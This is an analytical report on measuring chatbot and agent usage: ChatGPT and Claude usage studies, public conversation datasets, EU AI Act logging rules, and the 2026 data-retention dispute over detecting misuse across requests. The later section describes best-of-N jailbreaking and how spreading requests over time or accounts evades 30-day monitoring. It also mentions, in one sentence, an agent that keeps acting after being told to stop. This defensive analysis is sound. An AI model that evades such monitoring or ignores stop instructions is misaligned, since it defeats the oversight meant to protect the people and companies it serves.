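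Relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9 per cent of messages. An earlier ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders had put therapy and companionship first, but it drew on Reddit, Quora and online articles, and people are more likely to post about a chatbot that consoled them than about one that converted a recipe. The 1.9 per cent is a share of messages, not of people. If someone sends a hundred messages a month and confides in two of them, only 2 per cent of their messages count towards this category. At the volume of June 2025, 1.9 per cent would be about 50 million messages a day. The study also gave each message only one topic, so a request for advice on getting through a divorce may have counted as practical guidance.

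Computer programming was also rarer than many expected, at 4.2 per cent. Handa and colleagues at Anthropic had found that programming made up about a third of work-related Claude conversations. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that the figures differ because Claude has different users and because the Anthropic study counted only conversations that might involve an occupational task.

The paper's figures allow a rough test of the second reason. Work made up at least 27 per cent of ChatGPT messages in every month it reports, so even if every programming message was for work, programming made up at most about 16 per cent of work messages. That is still only half of Claude's share, so most of the gap must come from something else, probably differences between the two products' users.

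Keeping only work messages distorts other results as well. In mid-2025, writing made up 40 per cent of ChatGPT's work messages and 24 per cent of all its messages, which implies about 18 per cent of non-work messages. A study limited to work messages would therefore report more than twice the share of writing found outside work, and it would include almost no role-play, arguments or late-night worries.

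### Who is missing

The sample also leaves out many users and conversations, and each omission affects different results:

| Left out | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Business, Enterprise and Education accounts | Too little work and study. Some of the fall in work's share may come from people moving to an employer's account |
| The API and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent | Too little programming. The authors suggest that growth in API use may explain why technical help fell from 12 to 5 per cent |
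| Users who say they are under 18 | Too little homework, and perhaps too little companionship and role-play. Children who gave a false age remain |
| Users who opted out of model training | Perhaps too little confidential work and too few private matters |
| Deleted conversations | Probably too few embarrassing ones |
| Banned and deactivated accounts | Less of the misuse that OpenAI caught |
| People who were not logged in | Perhaps too few quick, one-off questions |

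OpenAI acknowledges the first two. Its *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) warns that consumer data understates total use at work and in education, but nobody outside the company can calculate by how much.

The study is close to useless for measuring misuse, even apart from the banned accounts. Fraudsters whom OpenAI had not caught stayed in the sample, but none of the five classifiers detects fraud. They would label a request for a convincing email from a fake bank as writing, and probably as work.

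The comparison of occupations covers an even narrower group, only users whose jobs the vendor could find in public sources. These people may not be representative, according to the paper. Deming was surprised that making decisions and solving problems ranked first or second in every occupational group with enough data to rank at least two activities, including sales. People in very different jobs may use ChatGPT in similar ways, or the category may be broad enough to cover most questions anyone asks at work.

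### OpenAI's figures for September 2026

OpenAI now publishes regular updates under the name Signals. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers July 2024 to September 2026 and again leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex. Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that work fell from 51.6 to 32.2 per cent of messages. Practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1 per cent (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Information-seeking has reached about one message in five, and Southern (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Data* that it rose less than earlier data showed.

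| | 2025 paper | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 47% in June 2024, 27% in June 2025 | 51.6% falling to 32.2% |
| Writing | 36% in July 2024, 24% a year later | 34% falling to 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | About 29% throughout | 28.1% in the latest data |
| Seeking information | 14% in July 2024, 24% a year later | About 20% in the latest data |
| Technical help | 12% in July 2024, about 5% a year later | 4.6% in the latest data |

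(Rijo calls the last item "coding help", but it is probably the whole technical category, which includes mathematics.)

Both the paper and Signals show work use falling. The latest Signals figure of 32.2 per cent is higher than the paper's 27 per cent, but this does not show a recovery since 2025, because the two series start from different levels. One likely reason is that they treat age differently. The paper removed users who said they were under 18, while OpenAI's documentation for the first version of Signals describes a sample limited to accounts with a declared age of at least 18. Users who gave no age are therefore counted in the paper but not in Signals, which may have moved the headline figure by several points.

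That first version used 100,000 messages a month. OpenAI also added random noise to the results to make them differentially private, which means that adding or removing one message can raise the probability of any published result to at most e^ε times what it was, plus a tiny allowance δ. OpenAI set ε at 2, which makes e^ε about 7.4. The guarantee covers one message at a time, so someone who sends hundreds in a month has much weaker protection, although the small sample will miss most of those messages.

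A sample of 100,000 messages can estimate a worldwide share to within about 0.3 of a percentage point, but estimates for individual countries and activities are less precise. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) offers data on 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries. Unless OpenAI has enlarged the sample, a country that sends 1 per cent of the messages supplies about 1,000 of those sampled each month. Around 320 of those concern work, an average of about two for each activity.

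*OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) is free to download and reuse under its licence. But it contains only finished percentages, so readers still depend on OpenAI to sort the underlying data and often to interpret the results. For example, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes a technology "moving beyond answers and into action". Its main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT do a task at work as outside work, which doesn't show a change over time. The 2025 paper found the opposite trend, with asking and doing level in July 2024 and asking well ahead a year later.

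### The AI Observatory

In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, as saying of the companies' usage data, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel and Shayne Longpre, a recent graduate of the MIT Media Lab, led a project to provide such a source. Their AI Observatory is a public platform that combines seven existing datasets of conversations that users had agreed to share. It holds 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 between about 5,000 users and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

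The project's main advantage is that it can apply one set of categories to several companies' models. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the companies' own reports are hard to compare because they cover different users, products and periods and use different categories. It also notes that none of the company reports it compared includes an estimate of how much conversation is political. OpenAI's 24 topics do not include politics, so a question about a candidate's tax plans would probably count as a request for specific information. Researchers who have the conversations can add a politics category and read examples to check it, which outsiders cannot do with the companies' data.

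An outside check also need not start from work. Anthropic had good reason to use a work filter in a study of the economy, but policymakers who take the result to represent all use of Claude will underestimate other uses. Longpre told Guo that no single company report gives a full account, and the companies' figures support this. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, computer and mathematical tasks made up 35 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai in February 2026. That is over seven times the latest share for technical help on ChatGPT.

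The Observatory's reliance on volunteers is a more serious problem than its size. It has an average of about 470 conversations per model, far fewer than each outside team had in Anthropic's pilot, but a random sample of 24,521 conversations would estimate most shares to within about 0.6 of a percentage point. The Observatory's sample isn't random, because its users chose to take part, knowing that other people might read what they wrote. Someone planning a fraud is unlikely to volunteer, and an honest user may avoid mentioning a diagnosis or a debt.

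The conversations are also dated. Even the newest are from 2025, before many people had AI agents working for hours on their behalf. Different teams collected the seven datasets for different purposes, so an apparent difference between Claude users and Gemini users may instead reflect whom each research project recruited.

For these reasons, the Observatory is a poor source for the percentage of people who use language models in a particular way. It is better for showing that a use exists and for testing whether a company's categories would have included it.

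### How public conversations mislead

WildChat, the best-known public collection, shows how strong these selection effects can be. The Allen Institute for AI built it by offering free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models and data. In return, users agreed to let the institute publish their conversations.

Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, found that more than a third of the roughly 500,000 English conversations in the first release involve fiction. Heavy users produced much of it. One asked for more than 30 variations on a story about a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to stop her parents' marriage. Deming reports that writing of every kind made up only 28 per cent of ChatGPT messages. One study counts conversations and the other counts messages, and they cover different periods, but fiction is very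 unlikely to have been as common among ChatGPT's ordinary users.

Researchers can also get different answers from the same collection. The Washington Post classified 458 WildChat queries in 2024 and put creative writing and role-play at 21 per cent, as Willison (2024) reported. Chance could explain a difference of about four percentage points at that sample size, but the difference here is at least twelve. The two teams probably defined fiction differently or used different sampling methods.

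Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a later release of WildChat, containing 4.8 million conversations, with records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They found that WildChat conversations as a whole resemble those of Copilot's most active users. Over the period they studied, requests to generate text grew from 23 to 55 per cent of conversations in WildChat, but only from 6 to 12 per cent on Copilot. Copilot is an imperfect comparison because it is part of a search engine and people mostly use it to look things up, but ChatGPT's figures also suggest that WildChat is unusual.

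Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in WildChat's traffic in the later months, caused by large numbers of prompts built on identical templates. The prompts asked for translations or for the names in a piece of text, and someone had evidently connected a program to the free service to send them. Counting translation requests in those months would make a few people's scripts look like a worldwide rise in demand for translation. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis.

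It is also hard to tell users apart in WildChat, which identifies them only by a scrambled version of their internet address. Colleagues in one office may share an address, and one person with a phone and a laptop may have two. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that looked shared or implausibly busy, along with their 677,000 conversations.

*ShareChat* (2025) takes conversations from links that users have made public. It covers several companies' products and doesn't rely on the free service that shaped WildChat. It has its own selection effect, because people share conversations they find funny, impressive or alarming, and few would publish a link to something like Ellen's letter about her rent.

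These weaknesses also apply to OpenAI's classifiers, since good results on WildChat may not carry over to ordinary ChatGPT messages, just as they did not always carry over to Claude conversations. OpenAI could test this by having people label ChatGPT messages from a few hundred consenting users, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

### Questions that stay open

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) compares the large company studies to satellite pictures, which show forests and cities but not life on the streets. The studies miss, for example, whether individual people change how they use a model. Deming attributes more than two-thirds of the growth in ChatGPT's non-work use to existing users, which suggests that people do change. But Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Copilot users for up to six months and found that their habits barely changed, and that the user population changed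 because new users differed from old ones.

The products may really differ. But a group of ChatGPT users can also become less work-oriented without anyone changing their habits, if those who mostly used it for work move to an employer's account. OpenAI could check this by following individual users, but the Observatory has only about five conversations per user, which is too few to do the same.

Neither source can show how common misuse is, because OpenAI's sample excludes accounts the company banned and the Observatory depends on volunteers. OpenAI's study also deliberately excludes children, who may be among the people whose use most worries the public. Neither source covers assistants like the one in the bank's app.

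Even for the conversations they contain, the records don't show what happens after the user leaves. A researcher could read all of Ellen's exchange and judge the letter polite, firm and legally sound, but wouldn't know whether she sent it or what rent she pays now.

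## Models inside other companies' products and agents

Suppose a pipe bursts in Ellen Marsh's bakery and she claims £6,400 through her insurer's website. The insurer handles small claims with an agent it built on Claude. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The insurer's agent can look up policies, check invoices and order payments.

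### Two records of one claim

Claude can't open the insurer's files itself. The software first sends it the insurer's standing instructions, Ellen's claim form and a list of the available tools. Claude replies with a tool call, a structured message telling the software to take an action, such as finding Ellen's policy. The software finds the policy and sends it to Claude in a second request, together with everything from the first. Claude then asks for her previous claims, and the exchange continues until Claude calls the payment tool with an amount. A simple claim might take six requests.

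If the insurer buys access directly from Anthropic and has no zero-data-retention contract, Anthropic receives and may store all six. They could contain more private detail than most chats, including Ellen's address and the plumber's invoice. But they arrive under an API key, a secret code that identifies the insurer's account. Anthropic receives nothing more once the software stops sending requests.

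| | Anthropic's record | The insurer's record |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | The insurer's account, and any names left in the text | Ellen, her policy and her earlier claims |
| What the product is for | Whatever the instructions reveal | Its design, tests and approvals |
| What the agent did | Each tool call, and any result the software sent back | Each call, whether the software carried it out, and any work done by other companies' models |
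| Human review | Only what appears in the text | Who approved the payment, and when |
| What happened next | Nothing after the last request | The payment, and any complaint or appeal |

If a claims handler reviewed the agent's decision and cut the payment to £4,000, Anthropic's record would still show a call for £6,400. The record would look the same if the insurer had been testing the agent on a made-up claim.

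The insurer's record is better only if the insurer keeps it. A company that stores its agent's final decision but not the steps before it may be unable to explain a year later why the agent rejected an invoice.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic faced these limits when it studied how much independence people give to agents. The study, published in February 2026, used data from Anthropic's public API and from Claude Code. The API serves thousands of customers with many kinds of agent, but Anthropic could examine their tool calls only one at a time. Claude Code is a single product used overwhelmingly for programming, but Anthropic can follow its sessions from start to finish because it makes the product.

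Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API. Claude read each call along with the instructions and conversation that came before it, and judged what the agent was doing and whether a person seemed to be involved. It also scored each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, where a risk score of 1 meant no consequences if something went wrong and 10 meant possible substantial harm. The system then grouped similar calls and dropped any group with too few calls or customers.

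Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Claude classified 80 per cent of calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent as having a person involved in some way. It classified 0.8 per cent of calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, as irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

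The true figure for human involvement could be higher or lower than 73 per cent. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgements, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes identified a person where there was none. This could happen with Ellen's claim form, because she wrote it but isn't supervising the agent. Anthropic therefore calls its estimates an upper bound. But it also acknowledges that people may review an agent's work later in the customer's own systems, where Anthropic can't see them. The count would then leave out even a claims handler who approves every payment.

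Human involvement also seemed to fall as tasks got harder, from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that the harder tasks may come from experienced users, who supervise less closely.

The riskiest groups of calls are the hardest to interpret. In one, agents built ways to steal API keys, disguised as ordinary software features. This group had an average risk score of 6.0 and an autonomy score of 8.0. Anthropic believes that many such calls were security tests, but it couldn't distinguish them from real thefts. It also couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades that some agents ordered took place. In other groups, agents retrieved patients' medical records or moved containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory. The scores can rank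 these groups, but they don't show which were real, and a safety team would want to know that first.

Sampling by tool call also over-represents long jobs, just as sampling Claude's answers over-represents long conversations. The "nearly half" figure is therefore software's share of tool calls, and its share of the agents in use could be much smaller.

Anthropic could see more of how Claude worked in Claude Code, where it measured how long Claude ran before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, so the later drop may reflect new users with smaller tasks.

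People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Both findings fit that conclusion, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work.

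Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of its stops). People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical details or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions). Anthropic doesn't know whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

Anthropic can't measure any of this for the insurer's agent, where it can count only one account. In its own product it can count the people using it, and a later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

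### Why the requests don't join up

Anthropic wrote that it had no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. For an agent as simple as this one, though, a program could probably link them by looking for overlap, because each request about Ellen's claim repeats the earlier ones.

Larger agents make it harder to link the requests that belong to one task. They shorten or summarise the history to save money, so the tenth request may share little text with the first. They also divide the work between several copies of a model, each given only the instructions for its own part. The insurer might have one copy check the invoice and another draft the letter to Ellen, while a different company's model examines the photographs. Anthropic would then see two small jobs with no obvious connection, and would not see the third. Thousands of other claims would arrive under the same key with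 the same standing instructions.

The steps of a harmful task can each look harmless. Listing customers who haven't logged in for a year is ordinary office work, and so is drafting an email about a security problem with an account. Someone who does both and then builds a copy of the login page is probably preparing a fraud. A classifier that checks each step separately can miss how they fit together.

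Anthropic calls for companies to develop ways to link requests while protecting privacy. An operator could help today by attaching a task number to each request, but a fraudster who runs an agent has no reason to number them honestly.

### API traffic in the Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. It sorts usage by occupational task, and since September 2025 it has covered API traffic as well as the Claude app. In its first analysis of API traffic, Anthropic found that 77 per cent of business use was what it calls automation, in which the user hands over a task with little further input, compared with about 50 per cent of use on Claude.ai.

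In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) studied a million conversations from the app and the API from one week in February. The ten most common tasks made up 33 per cent of API traffic, up from 28 per cent in August 2025. Two kinds of work at least doubled their share in three months. One was sales, including researching potential customers and drafting unsolicited emails to them. The other was trading, where agents watched markets and proposed investments.

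The same edition reports a sharp fall in automation on the API, which would be a reversal, but its introduction describes the matching rise in collaborative use as slight. The main text gives no figure for either. The fall may be partly because Claude Code had become a large share of the sampled API traffic. People often use it interactively, so its growth could lower the automated share even if companies such as insurers and retailers automated as much as before.

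Claude Code also affects the count of tasks because it splits a piece of programming into smaller API calls, and the Index labels each call as a separate task. One request to fix a bug may therefore appear in the data as separate tasks for reading an error report, editing code and running tests. The percentages are shares of calls, so they can't be used to work out how many products are built on Claude or how many people use those products.

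For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling, which allows comparisons by day and hour. Personal use was less common on the API and in Claude Code than in the chat app, but it rose at weekends on all three. The edition's API figures cover only traffic routed directly through Anthropic. If Ellen's insurer used Claude through Amazon, its claims would be missing from those figures. Large companies with existing cloud contracts may be especially likely to buy Claude this way, so the Index could under-represent the kinds of work they do.

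### Identifiers for people the developer doesn't know

An operator can tell a developer that two requests came from the same person without revealing who that person is. OpenAI and Anthropic both let API customers attach an end-user identifier to each request. Operators usually create this identifier by hashing something they already store, such as an email address. A hash function turns text into a random-looking string of fixed length. The same address always produces the same string, but nobody can run the function backwards to recover the address.

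Anyone with a list of a million email addresses can still hash them all and look for a match. A careful operator therefore adds a secret value before hashing, which makes guessing useless to anyone who doesn't have the secret. Ellen also has one identifier at her bank and another at her insurer as a result, so the developer can't connect the two.

Suppose the insurer's customers send 200,000 requests in a month and a classifier flags 40 as attempts to write fake invoices. Without identifiers, the developer sees only that one in 5,000 requests from a respectable company was flagged, and might reasonably attribute the flags to classifier errors. If identifiers show that 38 of the 40 came from one customer, deliberate misuse becomes a more likely explanation. The developer can give the identifier to the insurer, which can check the customer's claims history for evidence that may confirm or rule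 out fraud. The developer can also block that customer without cutting off the whole insurer.

When identifiers are missing, the developer must either tolerate the misuse or punish everyone behind the account. Incorrectly assigned identifiers can make the developer miscount users. If the insurer's programmers send the same string for every customer, perhaps because they left a test value in place, 30,000 people look like one heavy user. An operator that generates a new string for each request makes one persistent fraudster look like hundreds of people who each tried something once.

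The developer can't easily check any of this. A business that resells access to a model could invent identifiers to make its traffic look ordinary, and a person who opens several accounts with the insurer will have several identifiers, as networks of false accounts do elsewhere. Even an accurate identifier shows only who sent a request, not which claim it belongs to, so it solves only part of the problem Anthropic met in its study. Some agents, such as one that checks the insurer's old files overnight, have no end user to identify.

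### What European law will require

A record-keeping law would sensibly start with the operator, who has the fuller record. The European Union's AI Act mostly does, but only for uses it classes as high-risk, and those rules don't apply yet.

Under the Act, the provider of an AI system is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in its work. An insurer that builds its own system on Claude is usually both. If it buys the finished system from a software company, that company is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. Anthropic has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

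*Article 12*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, track the system's performance after release and monitor its operation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. Companies must record relevant events but not necessarily every word of every prompt, so two companies could both comply with logs of very different value to an investigator.

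Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on their internal governance keep these logs with the records those rules already require, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the same article. Deployers have a similar six-month minimum, according to the appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation. Model developers commonly delete API content after 30 days, so an operator that relied on its supplier's logs would fall about five months short of the minimum.

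Providers must also run a system for monitoring their products after release. If a deployer discovers a serious incident, it must tell the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. These reports needn't reach the company that trained the model inside the product, so Anthropic could remain unaware of an incident that both the insurer and the regulator knew about.

Among general-purpose models, the Act concentrates on the most capable, which it describes as posing systemic risk. Their developers must assess and reduce those risks, and track and report serious incidents, but they don't have to log every use. A voluntary code of practice asks them to monitor these models after release as part of managing the risks. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the European Commission presents the code as a practical way to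 comply. Unlike an official technical standard, the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company has complied, and the Commission hadn't yet requested a standard for general-purpose models.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates when it amended the Act in July 2026. One reason was that Europe's standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to comply. The amendment didn't defer the duties that already applied to general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe (2026) points out.

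| Duties | Who has them | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including incident reporting for the most capable | The model's developer | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Logs for listed high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs | The system's provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Logs for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots | The system's provider and deployer | 2 August 2028 |

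Many uses will remain outside the logging rules after 2028. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists exam scoring, credit scoring and recruitment software among the high-risk uses, and states that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. In insurance, the list covers assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health cover, so it probably doesn't include an agent that decides whether to pay a baker's claim for a wet floor. The insurer would have to tell customers when they were dealing with an AI system, but the Act wouldn't require it to log how the agent made its decisions.

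Most of the programming that dominates API traffic is also likely to fall outside these rules. Purely personal use and systems used only for military or national security purposes are excluded too. The Act covers foreign companies that put AI systems on the EU market, but Ellen lives in Whitby, and an insurer that served only British customers would ordinarily have no duties under it.

### Staff who use their own accounts

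All these rules depend on a company knowing that it is using AI. Suppose one of the insurer's claims handlers finds the official agent slow, pastes Ellen's claim into a personal ChatGPT account and asks whether the plumber's price is reasonable. OpenAI has the conversation but may not know that the user works for an insurer. The insurer's file on Ellen doesn't show that a second model influenced the decision, and neither do its API logs, even though the logs are complete.

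Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT showed that work on personal accounts is common. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic classed about 35 per cent of weekday conversations in its chat app and Cowork, its agent for office tasks, as personal, and the rest as work or study. Neither study shows how much of the work was hidden from employers. Many of the users are self-employed, and many employers allow staff to use whichever assistant they like.

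A developer can't tell from its logs whether employees have permission to use its model, because that is between them and their employer, so somebody has to ask the employees. Anthropic's researchers began a large survey of Claude users in April 2026 and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their conversations. They asked what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, on a five-point scale from "almost none" to "nearly all". The published findings cover respondents' experiences of AI and their expectations and hopes for it, but not whether their employers knew they used it.

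The survey showed that people's conversations with Claude can be a poor guide to their jobs. Managers made up 23 per cent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 per cent of sessions. Anthropic thinks managers use Claude for other things. An employer that inferred AI users' jobs from the subjects of their requests would undercount managers in the same way.

The sample would be a poor basis for estimating unsanctioned use, even if the survey had asked the right question. It included only Claude users with at least five sessions, and about 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing, compared with 4 per cent of American workers. People breaking their employer's rules might also hesitate to answer a survey linked to their account.

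The wording of the question would matter as much as the sample. "Have you used an AI tool that your employer did not provide?" would count the claims handler even if the insurer had no objection. "Have you used AI in a way that broke your employer's rules?" would miss the claims handler if the insurer had never written any rules. Someone whose manager knows about the official agent but not the personal account could answer yes to "Does your manager know that you use AI?"

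## The 2026 dispute over keeping business customers' data

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models. Any organisation using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let Anthropic, or the cloud host that sold it access, keep its prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic wanted the data kept so it could look for attacks that show up only across many requests. Banks, law firms and other regulated businesses had usually preferred ZDR, so many of them found the new models hard to use.

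In August OpenAI previewed a system that it said would find such attacks without giving its staff access to customers' data. Anthropic announced a similar one in September. By early December, neither company had clearly put its system into general use.

### From June to December

The rule applies to what Anthropic calls covered models, which it considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. It changed nothing for consumers or for businesses without ZDR, because Anthropic already kept their data. An organisation with ZDR could accept retention in one workspace and refuse it in others, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Ellen Marsh's insurer could therefore use Fable 5 to write software and an older model, still under ZDR, to handle her claim.

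By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained text. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes everything else after 30 days, though a second Anthropic page, *Covered Models*, describes 30 days as a minimum.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

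Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that customers generally understood the security argument but objected to Anthropic becoming another company that held their clients' information. They would have to tell those clients, rewrite contracts and satisfy their own rules on storage and audits. Some also handle material that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, so they could not let Anthropic's reviewers open it. This is Anthropic's account, and it draws on the customers who stayed to negotiate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that they were a self-selected group of large buyers.

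OpenAI did not follow Anthropic's rule. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to keep offering ZDR. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) does not name Anthropic, but says that some recent models had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, and that this conflicted with many organisations' obligations.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, 13 days later. OpenAI's preview may have affected the timing, but Anthropic had probably been working on the design for longer. Help Net Security reported that eight members of a group representing the security chiefs of large American banks had spent months working on the design with Anthropic.

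Until EFS is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR after all. In late November Anthropic still said EFS would roll out in phases from the autumn, so some customers may already have had it. By then Anthropic had extended the temporary exception to Fable 5.2, released that month. The exception covers customers' own internal applications and, by agreement, some products that other companies build on Claude. Anthropic can withdraw it at any time.

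Meanwhile, some of the customers with the most sensitive data are using these models under the arrangement that Anthropic considered inadequate in June. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but Anthropic has no stored text to compare. It has not said how many customers have the exception. These customers may be safer than average, since Anthropic knows who they are and chose them, but anyone who steals one of their API keys also gets the exception.

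OpenAI had planned to begin its rollout in September and publish a technical white paper. Searches in early December found neither the paper nor a notice that the rollout had begun. OpenAI may have sent both directly to customers, but outsiders still had little information beyond the August preview.

### Why one request is not enough

The two companies disagree about who should hold the data, but they agree that checking each request separately misses serious attacks. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could come from a student, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

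Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. It also mentions espionage and extortion campaigns. A stolen API key is another case, because the thief's requests may be unremarkable except that they differ from the owner's usual ones. OpenAI adds the danger of an agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop, which involves no malicious user. That instruction may not be included in the input of a classifier that checks only the latest request.

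A made-up example shows how weak evidence accumulates. Suppose one account in a million belongs to an attacker, an attacker is 1.5 times as likely as anyone else to send a certain kind of request, and the requests are independent. Each such request then multiplies the odds that the account belongs to an attacker by 1.5, so after n of them the odds are 1.5ⁿ to a million.

| Requests of this kind | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the account belongs to an attacker |
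|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.00015% |
| 20 | About 3,300 | 0.3% |
| 34 | About 970,000 | 49% |
| 40 | About 11 million | 92% |

Twenty requests are still poor evidence. If a company suspended every account at that level, about 997 of every 1,000 suspensions would be mistakes. At 40 requests, roughly one in twelve would be a mistake.

The attacker in this example could also hide by spreading the 40 requests evenly over four months. Any 30-day log would then contain only ten, which bring the probability to 0.006 per cent. Dividing the requests among four accounts has the same effect unless the company can tell that the accounts belong together. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argues for storing data for a "meaningful period" without explaining why that should be 30 days.

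Real requests are not independent, however. Even when you know whether an account belongs to an attacker, one request can help you predict the next. For example, companies pay security consultants to attack their systems, and a consultant who has asked one question about breaking into a server will probably ask 40. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to such a consultant and one in a million to an attacker, and their requests look the same. The probability that an account belongs to an attacker then cannot rise above about 0.1 per cent, however many requests arrive. The company running the model needs evidence that separates the two groups, such as a target that never hired the person testing it.

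Dependence between requests can also make the evidence stronger. One oddly spelled request for a forbidden recipe may be a typing mistake, but three hundred versions with different letters changed are almost certainly deliberate, even if none of them scores especially high on a classifier.

If requests were independent, a company would have little reason to store their text. It could keep a running score for each account and add to it whenever a suspicious request arrived. Anthropic already keeps classifiers' results for ZDR customers, so it could do something like this without the June rule. Stored text becomes useful when the meaning of a request depends on the others, as in Houze's example. It also lets investigators who discover a new kind of attack look for earlier cases.

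The argument for keeping text is sound, but how much keeping it helps in practice depends on how many attacks a company would catch with the text but miss with the scores alone. Neither company gave figures for this in its announcement.

### How the two systems work

Suppose a thief steals the insurer's API key and uses it to plan attacks on other companies. Under EFS, the insurer can keep its prompts and answers in its own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. When they find a pattern, they alert the insurer. The insurer's security staff read the requests, see that no colleague could have sent them, and cancel the key.

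OpenAI's system would handle the theft in much the same way, but OpenAI would also receive a short signal and could act on it.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | The customer, under ZDR. OpenAI is also developing an option to store it in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account, if it chooses this |
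| Who holds the keys | The customer, including for content that OpenAI stores | The customer, if it chooses this |
| What automated systems read | Related interactions, over an unstated period | A rolling window of traffic, of unstated length |
| What the developer receives | The category and severity of each alert | Not stated. Alerts go directly to the customer |
| Who reviews alerts | The customer. OpenAI decides on enforcement without seeing the content | The customer. No review by Anthropic's staff is required |
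| How appeals work | The customer can choose to show OpenAI the relevant content | Not described |

A customer can adopt each of Anthropic's three options (customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review) separately. Anthropic doesn't charge for them, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage and for reading and moving the data.

Even when the customer holds the keys, the companies' programs still read the text. A program has to decrypt a prompt before it can analyse it, and the model must read the prompt anyway to answer it. Under both companies' offers, their programs can read the text but their employees cannot. Customers need some way to check this, and neither announcement describes one.

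It is unclear where Anthropic's analysis takes place. The fees Anthropic lists include egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out of an account. This suggests at least some text leaves the customer's storage for analysis. But in the same announcement, Cognition, which makes programming agents, says it is confident that its customers' data will never leave Cognition's side.

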